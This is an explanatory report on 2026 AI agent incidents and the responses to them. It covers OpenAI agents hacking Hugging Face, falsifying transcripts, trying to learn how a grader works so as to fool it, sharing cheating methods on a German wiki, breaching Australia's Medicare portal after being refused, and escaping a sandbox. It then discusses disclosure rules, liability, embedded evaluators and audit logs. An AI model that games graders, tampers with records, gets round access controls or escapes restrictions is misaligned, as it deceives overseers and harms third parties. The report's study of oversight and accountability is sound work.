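OpenAI asked two nonprofits, Redwood Research and the AI evaluator METR, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the findings from six days at OpenAI's premises. METR took no payment but accepted credits for running OpenAI's models, and used about $400,000 worth.

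The researchers received more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, along with about 1,300 transcripts with full written reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated through the message board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, although OpenAI wrote that no tampering it observed had affected the logs its monitors use.

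In the outside review, Wijk and colleagues also concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked so that they could fool it, whereas Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents wanted the test's solutions. The difference affects the remedy, because hiding the solutions better would do little to stop agents that already had them.

However, the review could not establish what OpenAI's staff had known. OpenAI limited the review to events between 26 June and 13 July, and almost every transcript dated from 7 July or later. It excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in at OpenAI, and the company's own investigation. The account of who knew what inside OpenAI therefore depends on OpenAI's own statements. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), only the company's report covers the whole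 period from before the attack to the days after it.

Critics objected to these terms. In *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, Nolan (2026) reports that the policy researcher Peter Wildeford compared the review to a plane crash inquiry in which somebody had already destroyed the wreckage and investigators had only days to read the logs. David Krueger, an assistant professor at the University of Montreal, argued that groups like METR depend on AI companies for access and want to stay on good terms with them.

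OpenAI had planned a two-day review in late July, but when the researchers asked for more, it invited them back twice in August and gave them broader data. Wijk and colleagues believe this greatly strengthened their report. They also wrote that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. The extra access addresses part of Wildeford's complaint, but the review still did not cover the missing weeks or the company's decisions.

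The report itself offers some support for Krueger's point. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected judgment calls during drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. Disclosing this helps readers weigh the report, but a reviewer who did not need the company's goodwill would feel less of that pressure.

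More time would not have solved every problem, because complete records are of limited use if no person can read them. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the transcripts were so long that the researchers had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, described as often wrong or overconfident.

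### The wiki that OpenAI did not mention

In early September, an outside research group called the Nightingale Collective revealed a separate episode. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the group found about 17,000 posts by agents on DseWiki, a German programming wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents used the wiki to share answers and ways of cheating on their tasks.

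The agents first posted successfully to the wiki on 24 May. A moderator noticed in June and began deleting pages, and the agents created backups. On 21 June, visitors from OpenAI's network in San Francisco began browsing the site as a person would, and the editing stopped the next day. This is strong circumstantial evidence that somebody at OpenAI knew about the wiki two weeks before the security incident of 5 July. It does not show who knew, or whether they told anyone responsible for the ExploitGym tests.

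OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it. According to Nolan, unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressured them to keep quiet, and OpenAI denied that its lawyers had done so. Two members of Congress had already written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident to ask about similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, said the company had refused to answer.

In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had handled the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident and the wiki as a case of *misalignment*, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend. It said it had traditionally treated misalignment as a research question and described it in publications about its models. It admitted that neither the company nor the wider field had a clear standard for reporting such cases.

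The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* objects that OpenAI had already signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The article acknowledges that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts does not fit either category well. OpenAI's claim was therefore too broad, but this does not establish that the company missed a deadline. Even a prompt report under the code would have gone to regulators, not the public. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when.

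The code's deadlines run from when a company becomes aware of an incident, so they depend on whose knowledge counts as the company's. The judges in *Quoine v B2C2* were divided over the same problem. If the 15-day deadline applied and the knowledge of the people who visited the wiki on 21 June counts, the deadline would have expired on 6 July. If only senior leaders' knowledge counts, it might have expired weeks later, and a company whose staff did not pass on bad news would get more time.

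### What the new disclosure framework requires

The promised framework appeared on 16 September, when OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* along with reports on six cases. Any employee can flag a case, and safety and alignment staff decide whether to investigate and publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* lists three tracks:

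- **Ready for disclosure:** OpenAI aims to publish within six business days.
- **Minor investigation:** It aims to publish within 12 business days.
- **Larger investigation:** There is no fixed timetable. These are complex cases that may require notifying people outside the company.

These targets are much faster than OpenAI's earlier practice. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives 25 May as the discovery date for at least two of the six cases, so OpenAI took 16 weeks to publish those cases. In one, a model used an access key without authorisation while looking for earnings figures. In the other, a model uploaded a file to the internet so it could cite the file as a source. OpenAI discovered both in the same week that an internal team saw early signs of the July incident, so by the end of May it had several examples of agents misusing the internet. ITPro's *OpenAI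 reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes the company's admission that its past disclosures had been "ad hoc".

OpenAI's reporting deadlines are weakest for the incidents that may do the most harm. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face incident would have gone on the track without a timetable. An investigation may well need open-ended time, but OpenAI could still set a deadline for a short first notice. It effectively gave such a notice in July, when it disclosed its involvement after a day.

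The framework is also voluntary. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that existing US transparency laws would not have covered these events. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state alleges that OpenAI had made 27 loss-of-control incidents public but had told investigators about more than 80. The complaint also cites access to Australian government websites. Not all of the incidents were successful attacks, and some may still have been under investigation, but the gap is large for a company that had promised regular reports two months earlier.

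### Who can stop a test now

OpenAI has also begun to change its internal rules. In its technical report, the company promises severity levels that determine when staff must escalate a concern and a list of the teams that must respond. It also promises clear authority over the main decisions, including pausing or ending a test, isolating systems, notifying affected outsiders and approving a restart. OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all training and testing that gives tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

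The most important change is that staff should pause an activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, on-call staff could let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. That reason would not be enough under the new rule if the alert counted as severe.

Requiring someone to approve a restart would help fill the gap in the record for 7 July. But the published plan describes much of this as work in progress, and it does not name the person or role that will make each decision. OpenAI could name them internally without telling the public, as trading firms do, but an investigator would need to know that it had done so.

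An alleged incident on 20 September suggests the new rules did not work reliably at first. According to California's complaint, an agent escaped its restricted environment during training and used an outside chatbot. OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. If the complaint is accurate and the alert was severe, the response took about four times as long as the new rule allows. OpenAI has said it eventually wants severe alerts to shut down activity automatically.

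Bonta is suing OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, alleging that they created a public nuisance and broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading people about safety. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports the allegation that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI responded that it had investigated openly and that every major AI lab has identified the same problem.

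No court has ruled on these claims. If the state wins, the companies will be liable even if no one identifies the employee who should have stopped the tests. The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant per violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both companies, the penalties would total only $400,000, though it could count violations differently. A court order restricting how OpenAI tests its models might matter more than the penalties.

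### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have since agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the companies for longer. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff employee-like access, and compared them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised similar access in September. The company announced its first agreements on 16 November, and thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

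| Evaluator | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run; the scope of a second assessment is undecided |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about internal-only models |
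| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's statement that evaluators can see source code, training data and monitoring systems and talk with staff, depending on what each assessment needs. The July reviewers had less access, and their review lasted six days, while these assessments last weeks or months.

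Outside evaluators still have less access than employees. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded Nightingale, complained that no evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. If an unapproved employee contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

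Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. Readers will then at least know where evidence is missing, but this does not protect an employee who fears the consequences of speaking. Thezvi reports that OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers closely involved with METR's review, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. All three say the new terms make it easy for the company to hide things. They have reason to be critical of their former employer, but they also know how it dealt with outside reviewers.

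The July review could not establish who noticed that agents were misbehaving in May, whom they told or why the tests continued. The restrictions on messages and interviews matter most for these questions. Training records can show an evaluator that the agents misbehaved, but to learn the rest, the evaluator would need to read staff messages and speak to employees without asking OpenAI first. None of the four agreements appears to allow both.

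## An OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare statistics portal

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company searched its records of earlier training and tests for similar cases. By mid-August it had found that one of its agents had entered non-public parts of a website run by Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody at OpenAI had approved the intrusion, and Australian police have not investigated it. Almost 100 pages of emails and text messages show much of how the government handled the news. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled them in parliament on 23 November at a senator's request.

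### A question about skin medicines

OpenAI trains its models on research questions like those users might ask. One task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, reports the company's explanation that the agent was supposed to use published statistics. The agent used an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release, and it ran without the full set of safeguards in the company's public products.

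The agent had trouble finding the figures. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which reconstructs events from the tabled documents, it first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in Australia (still 18 June in the United States), it moved on to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal that gives researchers totals for health spending and drug subsidies. The agent got past the public part and retrieved both public and non-public data.

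Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the portal had refused the agent's requests and the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". His deputy, Richard Marles, compared the data to something behind a fence that was not very high. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had seen anyone's medical records.

People at OpenAI had therefore approved a harmless question and allowed an experimental model to look for the answer on the live internet. The unapproved strategy began when the agent was refused data and kept trying to get it.

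Some experts questioned whether this was a hack. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that The Record, a cybersecurity news site, studied archived copies of the portal and suggested that the agent may only have used access that the site gave every visitor. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told The Record that the question was still open. OpenAI later conceded in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to". That admission is better evidence than archived web pages because it went against the company's interest. Still, as of early October neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's logs, so outsiders could not check either version.

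### Where the 92 days went

The dates below are in Australian time.

| Date in 2026 | Who | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent | Entered non-public parts of the portal |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team | Had documented the intrusion by this date |
| 1 September | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive | Met Marles and did not mention it |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI | Emailed a Services Australia mailbox meant for tip-offs from the public |
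| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Services Australia | Found the email in a daily check |
| 14 September | Services Australia | Began testing whether the reported flaw was real, and warned its technology executives |
| 15 September | Services Australia | Confirmed the flaw and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency |
| 19 September | Prime minister's office | Learned of the incident |
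| 22 September | Services Australia | Asked OpenAI for details for the first time |
| 24 September | Albanese | Announced the incident publicly |

News of the intrusion took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. For the first 54 days, neither OpenAI nor Australia noticed it. OpenAI had a record of the agent's actions, but it was among billions of training and test runs, and nobody had looked at it. Australia's security agencies also missed the intrusion, and Albanese said an inquiry would examine why, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026).

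The government did not learn of the incident until 29 days after OpenAI did. The company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. That is a weak reason, because a rough description would have been enough for Services Australia to close the portal and start its own investigation. OpenAI had told Hugging Face about its agents' involvement within a day of making the connection. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, accepted the criticism at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him as saying the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

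Altman met Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, during those 29 days. It is not clear whether Altman knew about the intrusion by then. If he didn't, the security team's finding had not reached him after almost three weeks, much as the warnings before the July incident had not reached the people who could have stopped the tests.

The remaining nine days passed inside the Australian government. The first day and a half went by because OpenAI had written to a mailbox that staff checked only once a day. Services Australia then took until 15 September, with a weekend in between, to confirm the flaw. Some checking was sensible because an inbox for public tip-offs presumably receives plenty of false alarms. The next four days are harder to justify. The agency now knew that the flaw was real and which company's software had used it, but the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security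 Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nothing until 19 September.

Services Australia also waited 12 days to ask OpenAI for details, although OpenAI had offered a briefing in its first email. Gallagher said the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until officials held a technical briefing with the company on 22 September. The government later closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems.

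OpenAI's review had also found activity on three other Australian websites. The company told the Victorian health department on 10 September and the New South Wales crime statistics bureau on 18 September. It told the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare only on 24 September, the day of Albanese's announcement. Bot Mutiny reports OpenAI's explanation that this activity did not meet its thresholds for disclosure because the data its agents obtained seemed to be public. But OpenAI also says that agents tried and failed to get past the institute's access controls. An organisation would normally want to know about a failed break-in, and OpenAI has not explained the thresholds in its post.

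### OpenAI's changing account

OpenAI's email of 10 September and its post of 28 September differ on what the agent did in the Medicare portal.

| | Email to Services Australia | Public post |
|---|---|---|
| Internal files | The agent read parts of program files and settings, and obtained a list of files | The agent retrieved internal files and reviewed source code |
| Credentials | No evidence that it accessed any | It retrieved credentials |
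| Changes to the server | It created one small test file | It wrote files |
| Patient records | No evidence of access | Not accessed |

The most serious difference concerns credentials, meaning passwords, keys and anything else that proves a user's right to enter a system. An agency told that its credentials are safe has less reason to replace them immediately, and until it does, anyone with a copy may be able to use them. The difference does not show that anyone misused these credentials.

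OpenAI may have learned more between the two dates, and finding "no evidence" by 10 September did not rule out that some existed. But the company had already spent 29 days validating the facts, so a reader would have taken the email as a considered finding. OpenAI could have avoided giving that impression by listing what it had not yet checked.

Its first public statement was narrower still. On 24 September a spokesperson told Information Age that the information accessed "included aggregate health statistics and internal file names". OpenAI had already told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of the files themselves.

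Guardian Australia reported that OpenAI's legal and security teams had also used AI to write parts of the email, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*. A few days earlier, Kwon had told parliament that he did not think they had, but promised to check. A source told the newspaper that employees had reviewed the final version and sent it themselves. Nothing suggests that the software introduced the mistake about credentials, but the people who approved the text are accountable for it either way.

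### Why nobody was charged

When Albanese announced the incident, he said the government would seek urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the police. He added that there would "obviously be legal consequences". Seven weeks later there had been none, and he did not answer directly when reporters asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an automated summary of news reports, says the agent accessed the data without breaking any current law, but gives no legal reasoning.

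The Australian Federal Police said they had "not received a formal report of crime" and saw no need for further action at that stage, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. They did not say that they had examined the evidence and found no offence. Services Australia or the government could have made a report, but neither has publicly explained why it did not.

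A prosecution would probably have been difficult under Australian law. Section 478.1 of the Criminal Code makes it an offence to cause unauthorised access to restricted data, but only if the person intends to cause the access and knows it is unauthorised. The people at OpenAI who set the research question did not intend the agent to enter the portal's non-public parts, and they only learned two months later that it had. The agent is not a legal person, so it cannot commit an offence. Data is "restricted" only if an access control system protects it, so The Record's doubts about the portal would also have mattered in court.

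A company can commit this offence if it expressly or tacitly permitted the conduct, or if its corporate culture tolerated it. Prosecutors might have pointed to the forbidden internet access that an OpenAI team noticed in late May, more than three weeks before the Medicare intrusion. They would still have had to convince a court that OpenAI had permitted intrusions like this one by continuing its tests. That would be hard to argue if the people running the research task had never heard about the earlier access.

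This is a responsibility gap in criminal law, at least in practice. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said there should never be an argument "that someone didn't know the computer was loaded", but that argument may be a good defence to the existing offence.

### What the rapid review recommended

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led a rapid review of the incident. On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted them all, but it has not released the full report. Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. The public therefore cannot yet read any explanation the report may give of why OpenAI's conduct was or was not an offence.

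Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists several recommendations for AI companies, including mandatory reporting, within a fixed time, of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents. The review also suggests protections for people who report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. A rule that covered near misses might have required OpenAI to tell the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare about the failed attempts on its website.

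Other recommendations address the government's own failings. They include clearer rules on when agencies must pass reports of vulnerabilities and incidents upwards, better procedures for responding to them, and shutting down or isolating systems that do not need an internet connection. Clear escalation rules could have shortened the four days it took the news to reach the prime minister's office after Services Australia's confirmation.

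On criminal law, the review asks agencies to consider penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance" and a separate *failure to prevent* offence. A company would commit this offence if it was responsible for developing a model that engaged in harmful conduct and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. The government agreed to consider such an offence, but HeadTopics overstates this by reporting that it accepted the creation of one.

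The government also announced a new regulator for companies that develop the most advanced models. These companies would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, publish their safety frameworks, allow independent evaluation and report incidents quickly. The regulator could impose what the government calls significant penalties, and the AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise. The government plans to bring legislation to parliament in 2027. It has not published a draft law, a start date or a definition of which models would be covered.

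The length of the reporting deadline is also undecided. LBC's *Australia to create regulator after OpenAI agents broke into a government website* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament that they currently decide whether to notify, and that they would welcome a legal duty to do so. If Australia adopted the five days that the EU's code of practice allows for serious cybersecurity breaches, counted from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to send its email by 17 August, 24 days earlier than it did. A deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident would not have shortened the 54 days before 12 August. To shorten that period, the law would have to require companies to monitor their agents, or start the clock when a company should have noticed the incident.

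A parliamentary committee has since made 46 recommendations in its final report, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). The committee wants clear reporting deadlines and evaluators with employee-like access to AI companies. It also wants companies to be accountable when their agents perform tasks that a person would otherwise have done.

### Liability without an approving human

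Civil law often holds a company liable for something none of its staff approved. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal did this by treating an AI system's words as the company's own. California has done it by removing a defence.

The Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, came before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after the trip. Air Canada refused to pay and argued that it was not liable for information from the chatbot.

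Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that the airline is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot, so nobody had to find out who approved the chatbot or why it gave that answer. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

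Moffatt still had to prove *negligent misrepresentation* by showing that the airline owed him a duty of care, that the information was wrong, that the airline had been careless about its accuracy, that he had reasonably relied on it, and that he lost money as a result. Air Canada made his case easier by offering no evidence about how the chatbot worked. A company that could show careful testing might have a better defence against the charge of carelessness. The decision does not bind other courts.

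California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, covers far more than false statements. In lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by an AI system, it bars defendants who developed, modified or used the system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

AB 316 does not make defendants automatically liable. The claimant must still prove an ordinary legal claim, such as negligence, which requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and resulting harm. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and whether someone else was partly at fault.

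Suppose the carrier in the invented refund example sues the retailer in California over 9,000 false reports of transit damage. The retailer cannot use the defence that its agent invented the trick by itself, but it can argue that no reasonable retailer would have foreseen false damage reports from an agent trained to close complaints quickly. Much of the banned defence could return in this form, and courts will have to decide which arguments about foreseeability are legitimate. The carrier's best reply would be that the retailer did not need to foresee this particular trick to know that it should compare refunds with the carrier's records. The carrier would need the retailer's internal documents to prove that the retailer never made that comparison.

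Neither approach requires finding a person who approved the harmful act, which helps when the strategy is opaque. But they would have been of little use to Services Australia. The agency did not rely on anything the agent told it, so the reasoning in the Air Canada case doesn't apply. It could in principle sue for negligence, but its losses were probably limited to staff time and the cost of closing the portal and moving the data. Albanese called the direct implications minor. A claim that small gives a company little financial reason to change how it tests its models.

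### Should failure to prevent harm be a crime?

The case for the offence begins with that weakness in civil law. Damages depend on how much harm happened to occur, whereas a criminal court can also consider how reckless the company was. An agent that behaved the same way could enter a hospital's live systems instead of a statistics portal, and Albanese warned that the implications could be more serious in other areas.

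The offence would also direct attention to decisions that people did make. A court could ask who let an experimental model onto the live internet without the full safeguards, what they knew about earlier incidents, and whether anybody was watching. It would not need to find anyone who intended the agent to enter the portal. This is close to Porter's view that people who delegate decisions remain answerable for delegating them. Like the majority's test in *Quoine v B2C2*, the existing offence gives a company a reason not to look at what its software does. If the law required reasonable steps, choosing not to look would be evidence against the company.

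Australia already has an offence of this type for foreign bribery. Since September 2024, a company has been guilty if an associate bribes a foreign official for the company's benefit, unless it can prove that it had adequate procedures to prevent this. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because bribery is already a crime that a person commits, so it is clear what the company has to prevent. An AI system cannot commit a crime, and "harmful conduct" could mean anything from a data breach to a rude answer. Parliament would have to define it, perhaps as conduct that would be an offence if a person did it knowingly.

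Opponents can also object that "reasonable steps" is a vague basis for a criminal conviction when the field has few agreed standards, because companies might not know in advance how much monitoring or isolation is enough. This is a good reason to let the regulator publish standards first and to prosecute only companies that ignore them. It is a weaker argument against having any offence at all, since courts already judge reasonable care in industries where technology changes quickly.

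Another objection, raised in HeadTopics' *Australia AI Security Review Mandates Incident Reporting and Local Datacenters*, is that threatening AI executives with prison could discourage them from approving the data centres and model training that the Australian government hopes to attract. But the review's suggested offence is aimed at companies and does not mention prison for executives. Piper Alderman also reports that the proposed rules will apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia, wherever it trains its models. If so, a company would have little reason to build elsewhere to avoid them.

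The strongest objection is that punishment may discourage companies from finding and reporting incidents. OpenAI discovered the Medicare intrusion because it chose to search its old records, and Kwon said it was extending the search back to November 2025. If each discovery could lead to a prosecution, the company's lawyers might advise it to search less. The parliamentary committee's answer is a limited-use rule. Regulators could not penalise a company using information it was required to report about possible unauthorised activity, but they could still investigate independently and impose penalties based on the evidence they found. That seems a fair compromise, provided that investigators can demand the company's logs, because otherwise almost all the evidence would be in the protected report.

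As worded, the offence covers only companies that develop models, so it would not apply to a retailer that gave a purchased agent access to its payment system and never checked the results. Convicting a company also would not identify the employee who removed a safeguard or ignored an alert. European trading firms must name the person who approves each algorithm, and a similar rule for AI tests would identify someone a court could question.

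For an intrusion as limited as this one, a reporting deadline would probably have made more difference than a criminal offence. It would have cut weeks from the delay without anyone having to prove fault, whereas a prosecutor would have struggled to show serious harm. The offence makes more sense for cases in which an agent does serious damage after its developer has ignored warnings. Even then, its effect would depend heavily on who has to prove whether the developer took reasonable steps. Under the bribery law, the company must prove that its procedures were adequate, so it has a strong reason to keep records of them. The review's wording makes the lack of reasonable steps part of the offence, so prosecutors will have to prove it beyond reasonable doubt unless parliament reverses the burden of proof. A company with poor records could then be harder to convict than one that documented its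 mistakes.

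## Audit records for AI agents: what they must contain and how long they last

Even a good law is hard to enforce against a company that keeps poor records. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody can be accountable for what an AI agent does unless the agent is *auditable*. The paper calls an agent auditable if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence for someone to establish afterwards what it did, whether it broke a rule and who was responsible.

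### Five properties of a usable record

An auditor's verdict has to identify an action, its context, whether the action complied with a rule, who was responsible, and how trustworthy the evidence is. Nian and colleagues derive one property from each of these five requirements.

*Action recoverability* means that an auditor can work out from the record every action that a rule might cover, such as a payment, a database query or an approval. It has two measures: the share of such actions that appear in the record, and the share of necessary details that survive for each one. Suppose an auditor of the invented refund agent needs five details about each payment, and the log lists every payment but gives only its amount and time. The log scores 100% on the first measure and 40% on the second.

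*Lifecycle coverage* means recording the steps around an action, including failed attempts, retries, approvals and handovers. The refund agent might have filed a claim as a faulty product, been blocked by the photograph rule, and filed it again as transit damage. If the log held only successful payments, this would look like an ordinary refund. A reviewer would need the record of the failed attempt to see that the agent had got round a rule.

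*Policy checkability* means that software can decide from the record whether an action complied with a rule. The answer can be yes, no or undecidable. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a detail the log never captures, compliance cannot be decided however many entries the log has. The retailer allows refunds without a photograph only if the carrier damaged the parcel. All 9,000 false claims are therefore undecidable unless the log has a field for the carrier's report, which would let a program find them in minutes. Policy checkability applies only to rules that software can check, which excludes rules such as "treat customers fairly".

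*Responsibility attribution* means tracing an action from the component that carried it out back to whoever started the chain. *Evidence integrity* means protecting the record from unnoticed changes. Nian and colleagues rank this protection from level 0, where anyone with access can edit an entry without leaving a trace, to level 3, where digital signatures let outsiders check the record without relying on the system that produced it.

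The responsibility chain in this scheme runs from a user through the agent to its tools. An investigator could follow it from a false claim to the employee who put the agent to work, but not to the engineers who wrote the reward or the analyst who noticed the problem. To find them, the retailer would need separate records of training and staff decisions.

### What existing tools lacked

Nian and colleagues compared 11 earlier tools, tests and frameworks with their list. None had all five properties, and only two offered any protection against tampering. One of the two, by Ojewale and colleagues (2026), records model lifecycle events, such as the start of a training run, but not the actions of an agent that uses the model. The retailer would need both kinds of record, because the false claims came from weekly retraining.

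Nian and colleagues also present three studies of their own tools. In one, a scanner found 617 security weaknesses in the code of six open-source agent projects. They reason that an agent that attackers can hijack is unlikely to produce a trustworthy record. The weaknesses are only indirect evidence about the records, and the count may be inflated. When they ran a later version of the scanner on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, automatic sorting dismissed 615 of 680 findings as likely false alarms.

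The second study is more convincing. A program called Aegis checks each action that an agent proposes, then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person, and writes a signed record each time. In a test, it blocked all 48 attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless actions, with a typical delay of 8.3 milliseconds. At that rate, 10,000 harmless actions a day would produce 120 false alarms. If a person spent three minutes on each, the reviews would take six hours a day and cost the retailer $180, compared with $15,000 a day for reviewing every action.

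The third study tested what an investigator can recover when logs are missing. The researchers hid statistical signals in each agent's wording, then used them to work out which agent had written what. With every agent's identifier removed, this method was right only 21.5% to 24.5% of the time, and other methods were right at most 4% of the time. None of them is accurate enough to assign responsibility.

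Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully audited a working system, so their evidence better supports the claim that good logging is practical than the claim that it leads to correct verdicts.

### One entry for the refund agent

A good entry for one of the false claims might look like this:

| Field | What the entry contains |
|---|---|
| Time | 3 March 2026, 00:07:31 |
| Agent identity | Refund agent 7 |
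| Human owner | The head of customer service, by name |
| Delegated authority | Refunds of up to $200 until 31 March, signed by the operations manager |
| Versions | Model from week 10; refund policy 4.2 |
| Inputs | Customer's message and order; no photograph; no damage report from the carrier |
| Earlier attempt | Filed as "faulty product" at 00:06:50; rejected because there was no photograph |
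| Proposed action | Pay $40 as "damaged in transit" |
| Approval | Automatic, because the amount was within the limit; no person reviewed it |
| Outcome | Paid at 00:07:33; complaint closed |

An investigator could see within a minute that the agent changed the category after a rejection and that the carrier had reported no damage. The approval field also protects people from unfair blame. If it read only "approved", a reader might assume someone had examined the claim. The longer wording points to the manager who set the $200 limit.

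The entry does not show why the agent changed the category. The retailer could also store the agent's written reasoning, although this text does not always reflect what caused an action.

### How a hash chain exposes a later change

A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a fixed procedure calculates from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, and even a small change should give a different one. In a *hash chain*, each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it:

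*h*(*i*) = *H*(*h*(*i* − 1) ‖ *r*(*i*))

- *r*(*i*) is the content of entry *i*.
- *h*(*i* − 1) is the hash of the previous entry.
- ‖ means joining the two together.
- *H* is the procedure that calculates the hash.

Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a two-digit hash, and each entry is just a refund in dollars. To get an entry's hash, we multiply the previous hash by 7, add the refund, and keep the last two digits. The chain starts from 11. Later, somebody changes the second refund from $65 to $25.

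| Entry | Original refund | Original hash | Refund after the change | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 | 77 + 40 = 117, so 17 | $40 | 17 |
| 2 | $65 | 119 + 65 = 184, so 84 | $25 | 119 + 25 = 144, so 44 |
| 3 | $30 | 588 + 30 = 618, so 18 | $30 | 308 + 30 = 338, so 38 |

An auditor who recalculates the second hash gets 44, but the log contains 84. If the culprit also replaces 84 with 44, the third hash no longer matches. The culprit could replace that one too, but an auditor who had noted the original final hash, 18, would see that the chain now ends in 38.

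A two-digit hash is easy to cheat because changing $65 to $165 still gives 84. SHA-256, a common procedure that Aegis uses, has about 10⁷⁷ possible results, so nobody can realistically find a replacement entry with the same hash.

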